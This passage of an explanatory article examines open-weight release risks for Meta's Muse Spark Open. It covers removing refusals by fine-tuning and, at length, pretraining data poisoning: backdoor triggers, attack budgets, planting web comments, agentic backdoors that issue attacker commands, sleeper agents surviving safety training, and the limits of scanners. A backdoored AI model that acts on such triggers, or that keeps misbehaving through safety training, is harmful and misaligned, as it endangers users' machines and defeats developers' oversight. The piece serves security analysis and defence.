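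The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because Meta could not rule out a high rating for earlier, closed versions of Muse Spark before safeguards. Nobody can remove data filtering from a finished model, so Meta's tests of at least the first version presumably already reflected it. If so, filtering alone was not enough to rule out a high rating. The smaller Muse Glimmer looks like an easier case, because Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

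Muse Spark Open's extra safety post-training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs "without system guardrails", according to a PyTorch post from Meta's own team. That addresses users who download the model and skip the filter. It is much weaker evidence that the model is protected against users who train the refusals away, and the same post announced that Meta's TorchTitan software could fine-tune the model from the day of release.

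Meta's announcement included no results for copies that testers had fine-tuned to remove the model's safeguards. Meta published the weights first and promised a full evaluation report "soon", although it cannot recall the weights if the report draws criticism. The most useful result the report could include is a measurement of what the model can do in biology and cybersecurity after a well-funded attempt to remove its refusals.

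## Can poisoned pretraining data persist into released weights?

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who plants documents there may be able to teach a model something its developer never intended, which researchers call data poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. A poisoned model already has the flaw when it is released, so nobody has to tamper with it afterwards, and even people who download it from the developer's own page are affected.

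One might expect post-training to overwrite what an attacker planted during pretraining, since it comes later and changes the same weights. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Five of the eight authors, including Chi, listed Meta as an affiliation.

### Training poisoned models from scratch

Pretraining is expensive, so earlier researchers had mostly poisoned language models at later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, using the public code and data for OLMo, a research model. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. The attacker controlled 0.1% of those tokens (100 million), scattered at random through the training data, and knew nothing about the model's design or post-training.

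The team then post-trained the models on unpoisoned data in two steps, following Meta's recipe for Llama 3. The models first learned to imitate good answers, then learned from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.

The team tested four aims separately:

| Attacker's aim | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted |
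| Make it repeat its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted |
| Make it answer harmful requests | Yes | Did not measurably persist |
| Make it favour a product or a false claim | No | Persisted |

An attack "persisted" here if the poisoned model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. The gibberish attack far exceeded this modest standard, making up to 100% of responses gibberish when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so a developer running ordinary tests would probably notice nothing. The effect still persisted when the team cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens.

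The team compared the prompt-leaking backdoor with a hand-written method for extracting prompts from clean models. The backdoor did slightly worse in the smallest model but better in models with more than a billion parameters. The attack on beliefs could affect more people because it has no trigger and reaches anyone who asks about the subject. One poisoned model generated the false claim that California is larger than Texas.

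### Refusals and "sleeper agents"

The attack on refusals failed. Poisoned models given harmful requests with the trigger were not consistently less safe than clean models. But they often produced incoherent text, so post-training had not erased every effect of the poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complicated as a coherent answer to a harmful question.

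This seems to contradict the 2024 finding by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic that backdoors in "sleeper agent" models survived safety training, but the two studies tested different attacks. Hubinger's team inserted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, whereas the attacker in Chi's study controlled one pretraining token in a thousand, spread through ordinary text. Hubinger's study shows that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it didn't test whether an outsider could establish one by posting on the web.

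In this part of the experiment, Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's safeguard model, removed unsafe answers from the safety-training data and later judged whether the finished models' answers were harmful. Any kind of harm it tends to miss could therefore stay in the training data and go uncounted in the results. Llama Guard 2 also judged the clean models, so the comparison is probably sound, but a second judge would have made the negative result more convincing.

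Even a successful poisoning attack on refusals would give a malicious user of an open-weight model little new ability, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can already break refusals. The attack would be more useful against a closed model, whose weights the attacker cannot train.

### How much text an attacker would have to plant

Zhang and colleagues argue that tampering with Wikipedia alone could exceed the 0.1% budget. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so the altered text would be just under 0.28% of the total (Zhang's paper gives 0.27%).

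That estimate depends heavily on the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset. If its share of tokens is similar, the same tampering would reach about 0.004% of the data, which is far below 0.1% but still above the level at which gibberish persisted.

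Graf and colleagues therefore looked at public comments on ordinary websites, which they found on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed Dolma 3's filters. Together, these rates imply a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. This is feasible with automated software. The team did not post anything on real websites, where defences against bots might stop many attempts. Other developers' filters may be better or worse than Dolma 3's.

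The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Developers apparently cannot dilute this kind of poison by adding more clean text.

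The results of Chi's study are compatible with this. The effect in that study was clear at 1 million poisoned tokens but not at 100,000, and Souly and colleagues found a threshold between about 170,000 and 420,000. But Souly's team measured the gibberish before any post-training and says it did not test whether the gibberish would persist through realistic post-training. When the team continued pretraining another model on clean text, a different backdoor gradually weakened. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

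### Longer training and more capable agents

Zhang and colleagues describe their work as an approximation of industrial training. They used about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run, and their 7-billion-weight model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Muse Spark Open is far larger, and commercial post-training is much more elaborate than the experiment's two steps.

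They suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs to see what persists. *Gaperon* (2025) reports such a test in a family of openly released English-French models. Its triggers make the model switch language, and they worked more than 98% of the time in the 8-billion- and 24-billion-weight versions after training on trillions of tokens. Models can therefore learn backdoors even in long pretraining runs, though this is weaker evidence about how post-training affects them.

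*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested post-training more thoroughly. It shares three authors with the 2024 study, but not Chi. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training and made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run software on the user's machine.

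When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower, but an attacker may need only one success. Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on ordinary tests.

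The failed 2024 attack on refusals gives little reason to think that post-training removes dangerous backdoors in general. Safety training directly opposes that attack because it includes many examples of refusing harmful requests. But Hu and colleagues suggest that ordinary tool-use training may not correct a false association between a trigger and a command.

The amount of poison also mattered more than it did for gibberish attacks. With the rare trigger, one 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts after training on about 500,000 poisoned documents, while another did so on only 1.4% after 2,500. So 250 documents may not be enough for every attack.

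Newer evidence on beliefs is more reassuring. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, pretraining raised their largest model's preference (1.3 billion weights) by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Chi's study found lasting shifts in beliefs in models of up to 7 billion weights, so size alone cannot explain the disagreement. The two teams used different poison and post-training, and nobody has yet shown which difference was responsible.

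Poison is harder to filter out before training than a known subject such as dangerous biology, because it can be about anything. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted claims. The most effective poison in the study of agents was also ordinary prose. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poison can survive data-level defences, in tests that included defenders who knew the attack's exact method and target. That study used datasets written by other models, which developers are more likely to use in post-training.

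### Searching published weights for backdoors

Publishing weights lets outsiders look for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the text that poisoned them, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised fragments and picks out suspicious phrases. It then checks whether those phrases affect the model as a trigger would, for instance by making its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, which makes the search easier.

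*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the memorisation idea on a backdoor tied to the subject of Harry Potter. Only 1 of the 512 texts the model generated was related to Harry Potter.

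In a broader test, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, some from Meta's Llama series, and found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. The most successful method tried thousands of candidate triggers and ranked the real one first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and an auditor could not count on doing so if the trigger were an unknown phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. However, the models were small, and an attacker who adapted to the method could defeat it.

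Microsoft, Hughes and colleagues, and Khilar all worked with backdoors that researchers had added by fine-tuning. Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to detect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which examines the Gaperon models, suggests that these backdoors may work through the same components a model normally uses, in which case a scanner that looks for abnormal internal activity could miss them. Microsoft also tested only models with up to 14 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of Muse Spark Open.

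### After someone finds a backdoor

Closed models are trained on data from the same web and face the same risk of poisoning. But once a closed model's developer learns of a backdoor, it can block the trigger for every user. Meta cannot recall open weights, so it could only warn users and release a repaired version. Companies that had fine-tuned the poisoned version might have to repeat that work on the repaired one. Graf and colleagues warn that the repair may require retraining from scratch, which could be slow.

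Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software fits poisoning better than misuse, because the user of a poisoned model is its victim and has good reason to install the repaired version. The user still has to hear about the repair, and if a warning names the trigger, attackers can use it against anyone who has not updated.

Operators can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do and asking a person to approve risky commands. A company that runs a closed agent can build these limits into its product, but people who run downloaded weights have to set them up themselves.

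*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows that attackers can also add a backdoor after release by directly modifying a copy of the published weights, which they could then pass on to others. Downloading the weights from Meta's own page avoids that risk but doesn't protect against poisoned pretraining data, which outsiders can't inspect when a developer publishes only the weights.

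None of these studies reports poisoning in a model as Meta released it. Hughes and colleagues put the backdoors in their Llama models themselves, as did Souly and colleagues in experiments with Llama 3.1. Good results on ordinary tests would be weak evidence that one of Meta's models is free of poisoning, because the poisoned models in Chi's study and in the study of agents behaved normally until the trigger appeared.
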